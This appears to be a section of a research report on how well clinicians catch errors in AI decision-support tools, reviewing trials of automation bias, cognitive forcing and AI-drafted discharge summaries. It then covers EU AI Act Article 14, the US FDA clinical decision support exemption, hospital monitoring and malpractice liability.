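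### Why fewer errors might not show up in patients' health

The trial was too small to confirm the benefit the first study suggests. If treatment failures fell by 13%, as treatment errors did in the first study, the failure rate would drop from 2.0% to about 1.7%. A trial would need more than 130,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop. The first study could therefore be right about errors even though the trial found no significant difference.

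Even a 13% reduction may be too much to expect, because many of these patients get better whatever the clinician does. About 60% had a fever or infection. The raters in the first study found treatment errors in 57% of visits without the tool, but only 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure. If error rates were similar in the trial, at most one treatment error in 28 led to a failure within two weeks. An unnecessary antibiotic for a cold usually does the patient no visible harm in that time, although it contributes to drug resistance.

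Patients may be happier when they are prescribed inappropriate medicines. In the first study, 7.9% of patients prescribed such medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. A clinic that prescribed fewer inappropriate medicines could therefore do worse on this measure.

Clinicians acted on only some of the alerts, which probably made the benefit smaller too. The trial had no coaching or rankings to encourage them to respond. In the first month of the earlier study, before the coaching campaign, treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool, a difference that could have been due to chance. The comparison group may also have learned from AI Consult before the trial. If the researchers assigned clinicians without regard to their earlier groups, about half of the comparison group had used the tool until a few days before the trial began.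 Any lasting improvement in their work would make the tool look less useful than it was.

Agweyu and colleagues suggest that Penda's high standards left less room for improvement. This is hard to reconcile with the many treatment errors that the first study's raters found, though the raters may have applied a stricter standard than most clinics do.

Improved notes surely explain some of the higher ratings in both studies. Better notes could still help patients, for instance when another clinician takes over, but a two-week trial would rarely detect that benefit. The reduction in inappropriate medicines and the lower spending on antibiotics suggest that some decisions also improved, but neither finding is strong enough to show by how much.

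GPT-4o was already old when the trial's results came out in June 2026, and a newer model might catch more of the treatment errors that AI Consult marked green. However, 92% of the advice in red alerts was already good, so a better model would add little there unless clinicians acted on more of the advice. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* cites a study in Rwanda in which LLMs scored 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than local clinicians on a five-point scale. That study used written cases, whereas in a clinic the model depends on what the clinician asks the patient and then types.

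Testing the tool on higher-risk patients would make a benefit easier to detect. If treatment failed for 10% of patients, as it might among young children with pneumonia or severe dehydration, a trial could detect the same 13% reduction with about 25,000 patients.

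## Experiments with doctors who receive wrong AI advice

Clinicians in the Nairobi trial at least partly followed more than half of the bad advice they received. Some may have planned to do the same thing anyway, so this doesn't show how much harm the advice did. Researchers can measure the harm more directly by giving doctors written cases, planting errors in the AI's advice to some of them, and comparing their answers with those of doctors who received sound advice.

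### Errors planted in half the cases

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2026), by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All of them had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult GPT-4o's suggestions as well as their usual reference sources. One group got the suggestions unaltered. For the other, the researchers inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases.

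For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, then named the most likely one and up to three next steps. Each of these parts earned points towards a percentage score, according to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025). Three doctors scored the answers without knowing which group each came from.

| | Sound advice in all six cases | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
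|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases with sound advice, it scored about 62% on both measures in the three cases with flawed advice. On that assumption, the doctors missed nearly a third of the top diagnoses they would otherwise have got right, though they didn't copy the advice blindly. NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. The flawed advice presumably lowered the scores of those who read it by more than these averages show.

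Both groups had AI, so the trial compares correct advice with wrong advice and can't show whether AI helps overall. The experiment with wrong ratings on mammograms had the same limitation. Suppose correct advice raises a doctor's score by 10 points over working alone, and wrong advice leaves it 28 points lower than correct advice would (twice the trial's 14-point gap, since only half the cases had errors). AI would then help on average if it was wrong in fewer than 36% of cases. If correct advice added only 3 points, the limit would be 11%.

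### Would any wrong information do the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that wrong information has this effect whether or not it comes from AI. A misleading referral letter or a colleague's confident mistake can also lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. Qazi's trial had no third group that received the same flawed text attributed to a colleague, so it doesn't establish that doctors defer to AI more than to a person.

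Some of the deference may also have been reasonable. In two American trials with similar cases, GPT-4 alone scored about 90%, while doctors without AI scored about 75%. A doctor who knows this has good reason to take an LLM's suggestions seriously and little reason to expect errors in half of them, so a lower score doesn't by itself show automation bias.

The reply explains omission errors less well. In the flight-simulator experiments, students missed events because their aid did not alert them, so they had received no wrong information. The reply also offers hospitals little reassurance, because a patient with the wrong diagnosis is no better off if a colleague's mistake would have misled the doctor too. An LLM can also repeat the same mistake to many doctors on the same day.

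But the reply does affect which remedies look promising. If people find it hard to disregard wrong information of any kind, teaching doctors about the weaknesses of LLMs will have only a limited effect. The trial is consistent with this view but doesn't test it, because every participant had the training, and untrained doctors might have done even worse.

### Comparisons with doctors who work without AI

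Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, used the same kind of cases and scoring with 50 US doctors, half of whom had access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors with access to it made little use of a much better adviser.

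Pooled results are slightly more favourable. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy*, a meta-analysis by Feuerriegel and others, combined 15 studies with 498 doctors and found that LLM assistance improved accuracy by 0.20 standard deviations (0.12 to 0.29). That would be about four points, given the spread of scores in Qazi's sound-advice group.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* that clinicians using an LLM did not always do better than the LLM alone. Documents improved when clinicians had an LLM's help, but factual error rates were still about 26% to 36%. Three studies of time taken found no overall difference. Wang and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

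A 2026 article in the medical journal *JAMA* raised the possibility that a doctor's supervision sometimes lowers accuracy, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). Medical Economics reports that the argument draws on a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments with people and AI, at least 20 of them in medicine. But written cases make an LLM look better than it would be on a ward, because someone has already examined the patient, picked out the relevant facts and typed them up.

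A simulation in Spain removed part of that advantage by making doctors ask for the facts. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with virtual patients. An LLM played the patient and answered only what the doctor asked. In 140 randomly chosen consultations, a second system listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. In the other 120, the system still ran, but its suggestions were hidden.

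After adjustment, doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, a difference of 12.3 points (interval 2.7 to 22.6). The gain in the first-choice diagnosis was not statistically significant. The cases were deliberately difficult, and the doctors without the assistant couldn't look anything up, so the benefit would probably be smaller in ordinary practice. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

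When the assistant displayed a wrong leading diagnosis, the doctor's first choice matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the wrong diagnosis was hidden from the doctor, the first choice still matched it in 19 of 47 (40%). Most of the apparent deference may therefore be the doctor and the AI making the same mistake independently. After adjustment, agreement was 17 percentage points higher when the diagnosis was visible, with an interval from 3 points lower to 37 points higher, so the study doesn't settle how much harm the visible suggestions did.

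Doctors with the assistant also did 7.7 points worse on the easiest quarter of cases and much better on the hardest quarter. Some of this pattern would appear even if the assistant helped equally on every case. The researchers defined difficulty by how often doctors without the assistant got the case right, and each case had only about three consultations without it. If all three doctors happened to be right, the case counted as easy, and doctors with the assistant could only match them or do worse. The result therefore doesn't establish that hospitals should switch such tools off for simple cases.

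### Telling doctors when to doubt the advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors trained in AI six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in the advice on three cases for both groups. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light, both based on the average verdict of three LLMs from different model families.

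Doctors with this information scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three cases with flawed advice, they scored about 15 points higher on those. The 7.6-point gain looks like roughly half of the 14 points that doctors lost in the first trial, but the two trials used different models and the second had no group that received sound advice throughout. The confidence interval also includes benefits too small to matter.

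Doctors got both kinds of information together, so the trial can't show which one helped. The traffic light seems the more likely explanation, because doctors can't use a general accuracy figure to work out which suggestion to doubt.

The traffic light probably performed better on planted errors than it would in practice. The researchers had altered the advice on purpose, so three other models with unaltered reasoning had a good chance of disagreeing with it. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, the case may be difficult or misleading for the other models too, and the light could then be green. Doctors who have come to rely on the light may check those cases less carefully. A better test would use ChatGPT's own mistakes and report how often the light was green for them.

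### Letting the doctor answer first

Another remedy is cognitive forcing, which makes people commit to their own answer, or at least pause, before they can see the advice. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) varied when 70 US doctors consulted the AI, using the same cases as Goh's trial. One group answered first and then pasted the case and their answer into a customised version of GPT-4, while the other consulted GPT-4 from the start. In both groups, GPT-4 could set out where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed, and comment on each diagnosis.

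| | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Doctor with usual reference sources only | 75% |
| Doctor answers first, then sees the AI's answer | 82% |
| Doctor sees the AI's answer first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The group that saw the AI's answer first scored 3.0 points higher, but the difference could easily be chance (interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, that group scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16). We would expect this when the AI is usually right and doctors follow it more readily if they haven't yet made up their minds. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial doesn't show which order is safer when the AI is wrong.

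Doctors who answered first improved their final diagnosis or next steps in 52 cases after seeing the AI's answer and made them worse in 12. Some of the improvement may have come from looking at the case again, because the 75% baseline comes from the same doctors' first attempt. The study also can't show that the customised design was better than an ordinary chatbot. The doctors in Goh's study gained less, but they took part a year earlier and had less experience with LLMs.

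When the doctor answers first, an LLM can repeat the doctor's opinion, a problem older checkers didn't have. In the 58-case analysis described earlier, which came from this trial, the AI's list far more often included all of the doctor's diagnoses if the doctor had answered first. Recommended next steps also overlapped completely in 52% of cases when the doctor went first, compared with 24% when the AI did. This happened despite instructions for the AI to analyse the case independently. A doctor who sees the AI repeat their three diagnoses may take this as confirmation.

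In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested how a clinician's notes affect AI diagnoses, using 21 versions of eight models and 61 published hospital cases. They gave each model the case alone, then with an expert's notes, and then with the notes of an imagined clinician who had not thought of the correct diagnosis. The expert's notes increased the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, though part of the gain was probably copying, since the notes contained that diagnosis. The misleading notes reduced the share by an average of 5.4 points, but by 29.8 points for GPT-4o and hardly at all for Gemini 3 Pro.

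The misleading notes also recommended steps that could harm the patient. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the steps that reviewers thought could be fatal. Newer models repeated fewer of them, with GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting repeating 26% and Gemini 3 Pro 11%, though even 11% is high for a second opinion.

Lopez and colleagues tried two fixes. When told that the clinician was uncertain, three newer models regained the accuracy they had lost and kept the benefit of an expert's notes. The second fix was to run the model 20 times and keep only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. With this fix, models repeated an average of 5% of the potentially fatal steps, down from 32%, but it would also discard any good suggestion that appeared in fewer than half of the runs.

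A simpler solution would be to hide the doctor's answer from the model. The software could send the model only the case, hold back its reply until the doctor had committed to an answer, and then show the two side by side. The doctor's suspicions could still influence the model through the doctor's write-up of the case, but the model would no longer have the list of diagnoses to copy.

### When committing first doesn't help

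Even giving an independent answer first may not protect doctors from a failing AI system. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The researchers described the participants as physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. They told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%. Half the participants had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's.

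Participants' accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. Those who answered before seeing the AI's answer did no better overall than those who saw it straight away. On the last ten recordings, those who answered first were right 52% of the time, about the same as a coin toss, compared with 65% for the other group. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eleven, so the result doesn't establish that answering first does harm.

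The accuracy of participants' first answers did not decline significantly over the four rounds, so they could still hear the murmurs about as well as before. But they changed correct answers to wrong ones when the AI disagreed, and their confidence in their own answers fell faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the 96% figure led participants to doubt themselves instead of the system. Other designs that display a benchmark score, as Qazi's second trial did, may carry the same risk because the score doesn't reflect faults that develop later.

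Most participants did not recognise the failure. Six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked about changes in the system, only 18 said they had noticed. Participants got no feedback from later tests or the patient's progress, which might have alerted a doctor in practice. A fall from 90% to 0% within 40 recordings is also extreme, but a slower decline would probably be harder to notice.

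Neither trial therefore supports cognitive forcing as a way to raise accuracy, but it may still be worth the extra time. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that it could help doctors keep their skills. It also leaves a record of what each doctor thought before seeing the advice, which a hospital needs to measure error overlap or a decline in unaided performance.

### Explanations that help and explanations that mislead

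An explanation could help a doctor spot a mistake in the AI's reasoning, or make a wrong answer more persuasive. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested this with 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group had no AI. The other groups saw either a single diagnosis from GPT-4, a list of five with brief reasons, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

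| Format of the advice | GPT-4's first answer correct | Gain over no AI, in points (95% confidence interval) | Radiologists who agreed when the first answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | 65% | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Radiologists seemed much better at rejecting wrong advice when they saw step-by-step reasoning than when they saw a list, but those who saw only a diagnosis rejected it about as often. The reasoning therefore added little protection of its own, although Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helps doctors reject wrong advice. The step-by-step group did better overall than the single-diagnosis group partly because its advice was right more often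 and its members were somewhat more likely to follow correct advice.

The researchers tried to remove the first of these advantages in two ways. Step-by-step reasoning still did better in a statistical model that controlled for whether the advice was correct. But step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage when they kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong. They rightly point out that this second analysis excludes cases in which the advice made the most difference, but the benefit of the format itself remains uncertain.

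The figures for wrong advice also come from few cases, because GPT-4's first answer was wrong in only four to seven of the 20, depending on the format. A radiologist working alone might have made some of the same mistakes, as the Spanish doctors did when the AI's suggestions were hidden. The high agreement with wrong lists is still worrying. In three of the seven cases where the first item was wrong, the correct diagnosis was further down the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses makes doctors feel they have considered every possibility, so they stop looking for others.

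On this evidence, a developer could reasonably choose step-by-step reasoning over a list, but shouldn't count on it to expose errors. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that an LLM's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. A doctor can find nothing wrong with the explanation and still accept a wrong diagnosis.

### Checking an AI's draft

Doctors increasingly receive documents that an LLM has drafted for them to correct and sign. This reverses the usual arrangement because the doctor checks the AI's work, so the outcome depends on how many of the AI's errors the doctor catches.

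*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes an October 2026 trial that measured how well doctors caught an LLM's errors in a children's emergency department. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children who were going home to have their discharge documents prepared from standard templates or drafted by an LLM, and analysed 117. Doctors edited 48 of the 58 LLM drafts before signing. They removed 18 of 22 statements unsupported by the child's record, but caught only 6 of 22 abbreviations that the LLM had expanded wrongly.

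Doctors who have just seen a child can recognise an invented symptom or instruction from memory. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to notice because it usually reads like ordinary medical prose. For example, "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis. Software could prevent many of these errors by leaving abbreviations as the doctor wrote them, or help doctors catch them by highlighting each one it has expanded.

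Reviewers found no error with serious consequences in any final record. With 58 LLM-drafted records, that is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. Families understood the documents equally well in both groups. Doctors left most of the wrong expansions uncorrected, but their high editing rate would have reassured an auditor. As Yesil points out, a hospital has to compare the unedited drafts with the signed versions to find out what doctors miss.

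Editing can also remove useful material. JUCM, a journal for urgent-care clinicians, describes a South Korean study in which six emergency doctors worked on discharge notes for 50 cases. For completeness, an LLM's unedited drafts scored 4.34 out of 5, drafts the doctors had edited scored 4.23, and notes the doctors wrote themselves scored 4.03. The differences are small, and a shorter note may be easier for the next doctor to use. But the scores fit Wang and colleagues' finding that a person and an LLM together don't always outperform the LLM alone.

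### From written cases to practice

Qazi and colleagues assigned the flawed advice at random, so it almost certainly caused the lower scores, and the doctors' training did not prevent this. The experiments are much weaker evidence of how many patients would be harmed, because the researchers chose how often the advice was wrong. If the AI were wrong in 5% of cases, the same loss per flawed case would lower the average score by about 1.4 points instead of 14.

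The loss per flawed case could be larger in practice, because a doctor who meets several errors within 75 minutes may become suspicious, while one who has seen hundreds of good suggestions may barely read the next. Patients, tests and colleagues could also reduce the loss. A patient who doesn't improve may come back, and a blood test may contradict the diagnosis before treatment starts. In Nairobi, where all of this could happen, Agweyu and colleagues found no significant difference in treatment failures.

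Researchers tend to plant errors in cases that doctors would otherwise get right, which makes any harm easy to see. An LLM's own errors may fall on cases that doctors already find hard, as the Spanish simulation suggests, so they would lead doctors to change fewer correct answers to wrong ones. But these errors may also be more plausible than planted ones and harder to reject.

Researchers could not ethically plant dangerous errors in real patients' care, but they could randomly show or hide an AI's ordinary advice and later examine the cases in which it was wrong. They already use real records to study AI drafting. Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* describes a study of 1,294 hospital stays. For half of them, an LLM drafted the summary for a clinician to edit and sign.

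For diagnosis, such a study would have to be larger. Researchers would need about 140 cases of wrong advice in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in agreement seen in the Spanish simulation (57% against 40%). If the AI was wrong in 5% of consultations, they would need about 5,600 consultations in total, and a panel would have to establish the correct diagnosis in each one to find the errors.

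## What laws and hospitals require of human oversight

In the experiments with wrong advice, the doctor was the last safeguard. EU and US law also rely on clinicians in this role. The EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can supervise them. US law exempts some advisory software from medical-device rules if clinicians can check the basis of its advice themselves.

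### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Under Article 14, a high-risk system must let the people who oversee it understand its abilities and limits, notice malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. These people must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system safely. The developer must enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, a term used in the article. Other articles divide the remaining duties between the developer and the organisation that uses the system.

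| Developer | Hospital or plant operator |
|---|---|
| Builds in oversight measures or specifies them for the user | Assigns oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it |
| Explains the system's accuracy and limits | Follows the instructions for use |
| Makes the system log events automatically | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Monitors the system after sale and reports serious incidents | Monitors it in use, and suspends it and notifies the developer and authorities if it may be dangerous |

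Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal, since doctors who had been trained about AI still followed errors planted in its advice. A developer could arguably meet this part of Article 14 of the EU AI Act with a paragraph in the manual, unless technical standards require more.

The article also does more about commission errors than omission errors, because a doctor's ability to disregard a wrong alert doesn't help when the checker misses an error. A hard stop, in which an AI checker blocks a prescription and gives the doctor no way to authorise an exception, would be difficult to reconcile with the power to override.

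### Which checkers count as high-risk

The Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. This leaves out most older checkers, including TCAS, fixed-limit alarms in refineries and conventional drug-interaction alerts, even though they have caused much of the documented alert fatigue.

Most AI checkers in medicine are high-risk under the EU AI Act. According to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, AI falls into this category if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside body's assessment before sale. EU device law requires that assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so software that reads mammograms, marks polyps or predicts sepsis would normally be high-risk. The Act separately lists systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk.

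For control rooms, the high-risk list covers safety components in the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water. Chemical plants aren't on the list, but their AI could still count as a safety component of regulated equipment. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the definition of a safety component. It now excludes AI used only for purposes like convenience or efficiency, unless a failure would endanger health and safety. AI that advises operators on an overheating generator would probably still count as a safety component. Aircraft equipment stays under aviation law, and Article 14 doesn't apply to it directly.

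### Later dates and an unfinished reform

The Omnibus postponed Article 14 and the hospital's main duties without changing what they require. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules for the Act's own list of high-risk uses, such as emergency triage, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. Those for medical devices and other regulated products apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. A system already on sale before the rules apply to its category is covered only if its design later changes significantly.

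One reason for the delay was that the European standards bodies missed two deadlines for the technical standards that developers need. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

The Omnibus also weakened a general duty on AI literacy. Organisations must take measures to support their staff in learning about AI, but no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough. A hospital must still give the people who oversee a high-risk system the necessary training.

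Medical devices may yet be exempted from most of these rules. LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the Commission proposed moving devices to another part of the Act, where the high-risk duties would no longer apply directly. But the Omnibus negotiators kept devices under the high-risk rules. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), MedTech Europe objected on behalf of manufacturers, who wanted to meet any AI requirements through device law alone.

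The Commission's proposal is part of a separate reform of device law. The European Parliament's health committee voted on it on 3 December 2026, and Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that the full Parliament is due to vote this month. The German testing association TÜV-Verband, whose members earn money from product assessments, warns that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) argued against a similar amendment in March, on the grounds that devices would keep the "high-risk" label without meaningful high-risk obligations. Device law would still require manufacturers to manage risks, but hospitals would probably no longer have an explicit duty to give overseers training, authority and support.

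### The US exemption for advice that clinicians can check

In 2016 the US Congress exempted decision-support software from the rules for medical devices if it meets four conditions. *Clinical Decision Support Software*, non-binding guidance from the Food and Drug Administration, explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The current version (FDA (2026)), dated 29 January, makes a small correction to a larger revision from 6 January.

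| Condition | Example that meets it | Example that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from tests and monitors | Uses a radiologist's written report | Marks abnormalities on a scan |
| Works with medical information of the kind used in a patient's care | Uses a single blood-glucose result | Analyses readings from a continuous glucose monitor |
| Supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing it | Lists treatments in order of priority | Gives a patient an insulin dose |
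| Lets the professional review the basis of the advice independently | Shows how the patient matches a guideline | Raises a sepsis alarm |

The sepsis alarm fails the last condition because clinicians have to act on it urgently. The FDA reasons that they are unlikely to have time to review the basis of such an alert, and that time pressure increases automation bias. Software that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes the heart drug digoxin can be exempt, but software that detects likely digoxin poisoning and recommends the antidote cannot.

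Aviation regulators take a similar approach to collision warnings, testing the equipment beforehand and telling crews to obey it. The exemption is based on the opposite assumption for slower decisions, that clinicians who can check the advice will do so. In the experiments with planted errors, many doctors followed the wrong advice even though they had time and reference sources. The FDA says developers may sometimes need usability tests to show that clinicians can review the basis for the advice, but the exemption doesn't depend on how often clinicians catch mistakes.

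### What changed from 2022

The FDA's 2022 guidance generally required software to offer more than one option. Critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that the FDA had added conditions that weren't in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Under the 2026 version, software that gives a single recommendation still counts as a device, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

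That test is somewhat circular, because the clinician may need to see the alternatives to judge whether only one option is appropriate. But the old requirement wasn't clearly safer. In the experiment with US radiologists, those who saw a list of five diagnoses agreed with a wrong first answer far more often than those who saw only one.

The FDA also relaxed the second condition, so information can now meet it even if clinicians don't commonly discuss that information. It moved time pressure from the third condition to the fourth, which makes little practical difference because software must meet both.

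Lawyers disagree about how much the FDA's updates matter. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls them incremental, while Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) describes them as more than minor and calls it unusual that the FDA didn't ask for public comment first. The change on single recommendations is substantial for an LLM checker, since many useful alerts recommend one specific action to the doctor.

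### One prescribing alert under both laws

Suppose a doctor prescribes the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole to a patient who takes warfarin. An LLM reads the notes and medication list, warns that the combination can cause serious bleeding, and suggests alternatives.

In the United States, a developer could probably design this alert to qualify for the exemption. The LLM reads text, not images or monitor signals, and the FDA lists drug-interaction warnings among its examples of exempt functions. The alert should offer several antibiotics if several are suitable. It should identify the interacting drugs, cite a current source such as the official drug label, and point out if a recent clotting test is missing. The doctor can then check the warning in a minute or two.

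Explaining the model is harder. The FDA recommends a plain-language description of the data behind the software, with enough detail for clinicians to judge whether the data represent their patients. A developer that builds on another company's LLM may not know what data it was trained on. The developer could publish its own validation results and cite a drug label for each warning, but clinicians couldn't tell from that label why the model missed a different drug interaction.

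The same LLM might also warn that an infant needs oxygen immediately, as AI Consult did in Nairobi. That function would count as a device because the decision is urgent. The FDA assesses each of a product's functions separately, so a tool that reviews a whole visit could be partly exempt and partly regulated.

In the EU, the prescribing alert would almost certainly be a medical device. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 (*Snitem*) that software that uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions and excessive doses is a device. EU law has no exemption for advice that a doctor can review. The LLM would therefore normally be high-risk, and Article 14 of the AI Act would apply from August 2028 unless Parliament and the member states change the law before then. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out that the Act applies wherever the developer is based, so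 it would also bind a US developer that sold the LLM in Europe.

An old-fashioned rule that gave the same warning would also be a device, but Article 14 wouldn't apply to it. Neither Article 14 nor the US exemption requires proof that doctors make fewer errors with the tool, so much of the work of checking this is left to hospitals.

### Validation, monitoring and the off switch

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published voluntary guidance on using AI responsibly. It recommends that hospitals set up formal governance, ask vendors how they tested a tool, check its performance locally, train staff, and keep monitoring it in proportion to the risk. It also encourages hospitals to report AI safety events confidentially so that others can learn from them.

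A hospital can start validating a checker locally in shadow mode, with the alerts hidden from staff. The second Epic sepsis model needed very different thresholds in Michigan and at Emory, so a vendor's default setting can be badly wrong for a particular hospital. A paired-error audit would also show whether the tool catches the mistakes the hospital's own doctors make.

Once the alerts are visible, someone should regularly review a sample of overrides and judge which alerts were correct.

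Missed errors are harder to find. In the prescribing example from the start of this report, 10 of the 9,415 unflagged orders were wrong. A pharmacist who reviewed 300 unflagged orders at random would have a 72% chance of finding no errors. That result could seem reassuring even though the tool misses one error in ten. Reviewers can work more efficiently by starting with errors that surfaced in other ways, such as through a pharmacist's correction or the use of an antidote, and checking whether the tool had flagged them.

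Hospitals can also enter orders with known errors for fictional patients, as many US hospitals already do with their prescribing systems. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen et al., 2020) found that the average hospital's system caught 54% of the potentially harmful test orders in 2009 and 66% in 2018.

Someone also needs the authority to switch the tool off. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital deactivated its Epic sepsis alerts because COVID-19 had changed its mix of patients and the model was raising spurious alarms (Finlayson et al., 2021, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*). The hospital had a committee in charge of clinical AI that could make this decision. Without such a committee, a ward may have to wait for the vendor to stop a bad alert, and staff will learn to ignore the alert in the meantime.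 Hospitals also need a plan for working without the tool, particularly if staff have come to rely on it.

### Case review after a failure

Surgeons have long held morbidity and mortality conferences, where they review cases that went badly and look for changes that would prevent a repeat. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same kind of conference for harm and near misses involving clinical AI.

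A clinician who notices a problem reports what the AI produced, what a safe answer would have been and what happened next. Investigators then preserve the prompt, the output, the model version and the logs. They have to do this quickly, because the vendor may update the model, after which nobody can reproduce the answer. The EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short for some failures. If software gives a mammogram a low score and the woman's cancer appears 18 months later, the hospital may no longer have the logs.

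Next, a panel classifies the trigger, the mechanism, the effect on care and the corrective action. In one of the five illustrative cases, an LLM recommends trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole to an older patient on warfarin. The trigger is the choice of an antibiotic, and the mechanism is the LLM's failure to recognise that the two drugs interact. The main corrective action is a fixed rule that checks for the interaction, as older checkers do.

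Two reviewers agreed on all 20 classifications, but this is weak evidence that the method is reliable. Their initials match those of two of the four authors, and the cases were written examples, each with a clear error. In real cases, logs will often be missing and people will often dispute whether the AI mattered.

The proposal could also add to alert fatigue, because the suggested remedies for the five cases include many new checks, warnings and pharmacist reviews. Each is sensible on its own, but refineries ended up with thousands of alarms by adding them one at a time after incidents. A review panel should therefore consider which existing alerts to remove, as engineers do when they rationalise alarms.

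Mui and colleagues want the process to avoid blame but keep accountability by naming a person responsible for each corrective action. Clinicians are more likely to report their own near misses if they don't expect punishment. A court, however, may have to decide who should compensate an injured patient.

### Who is liable

In the United States, a doctor is usually liable for malpractice if their care falls below that of a reasonably competent colleague and injures the patient. A doctor isn't automatically liable for overriding a correct alert, or excused for following a wrong one. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) concludes that the legally safest course is to follow standard care whatever the AI recommends. Doctors then face little legal risk if they reject good but unconventional advice, but could be liable if they follow bad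 unconventional advice. The law therefore encourages them to use AI to confirm what they would have done anyway. If AI becomes part of standard care, ignoring it will become riskier.

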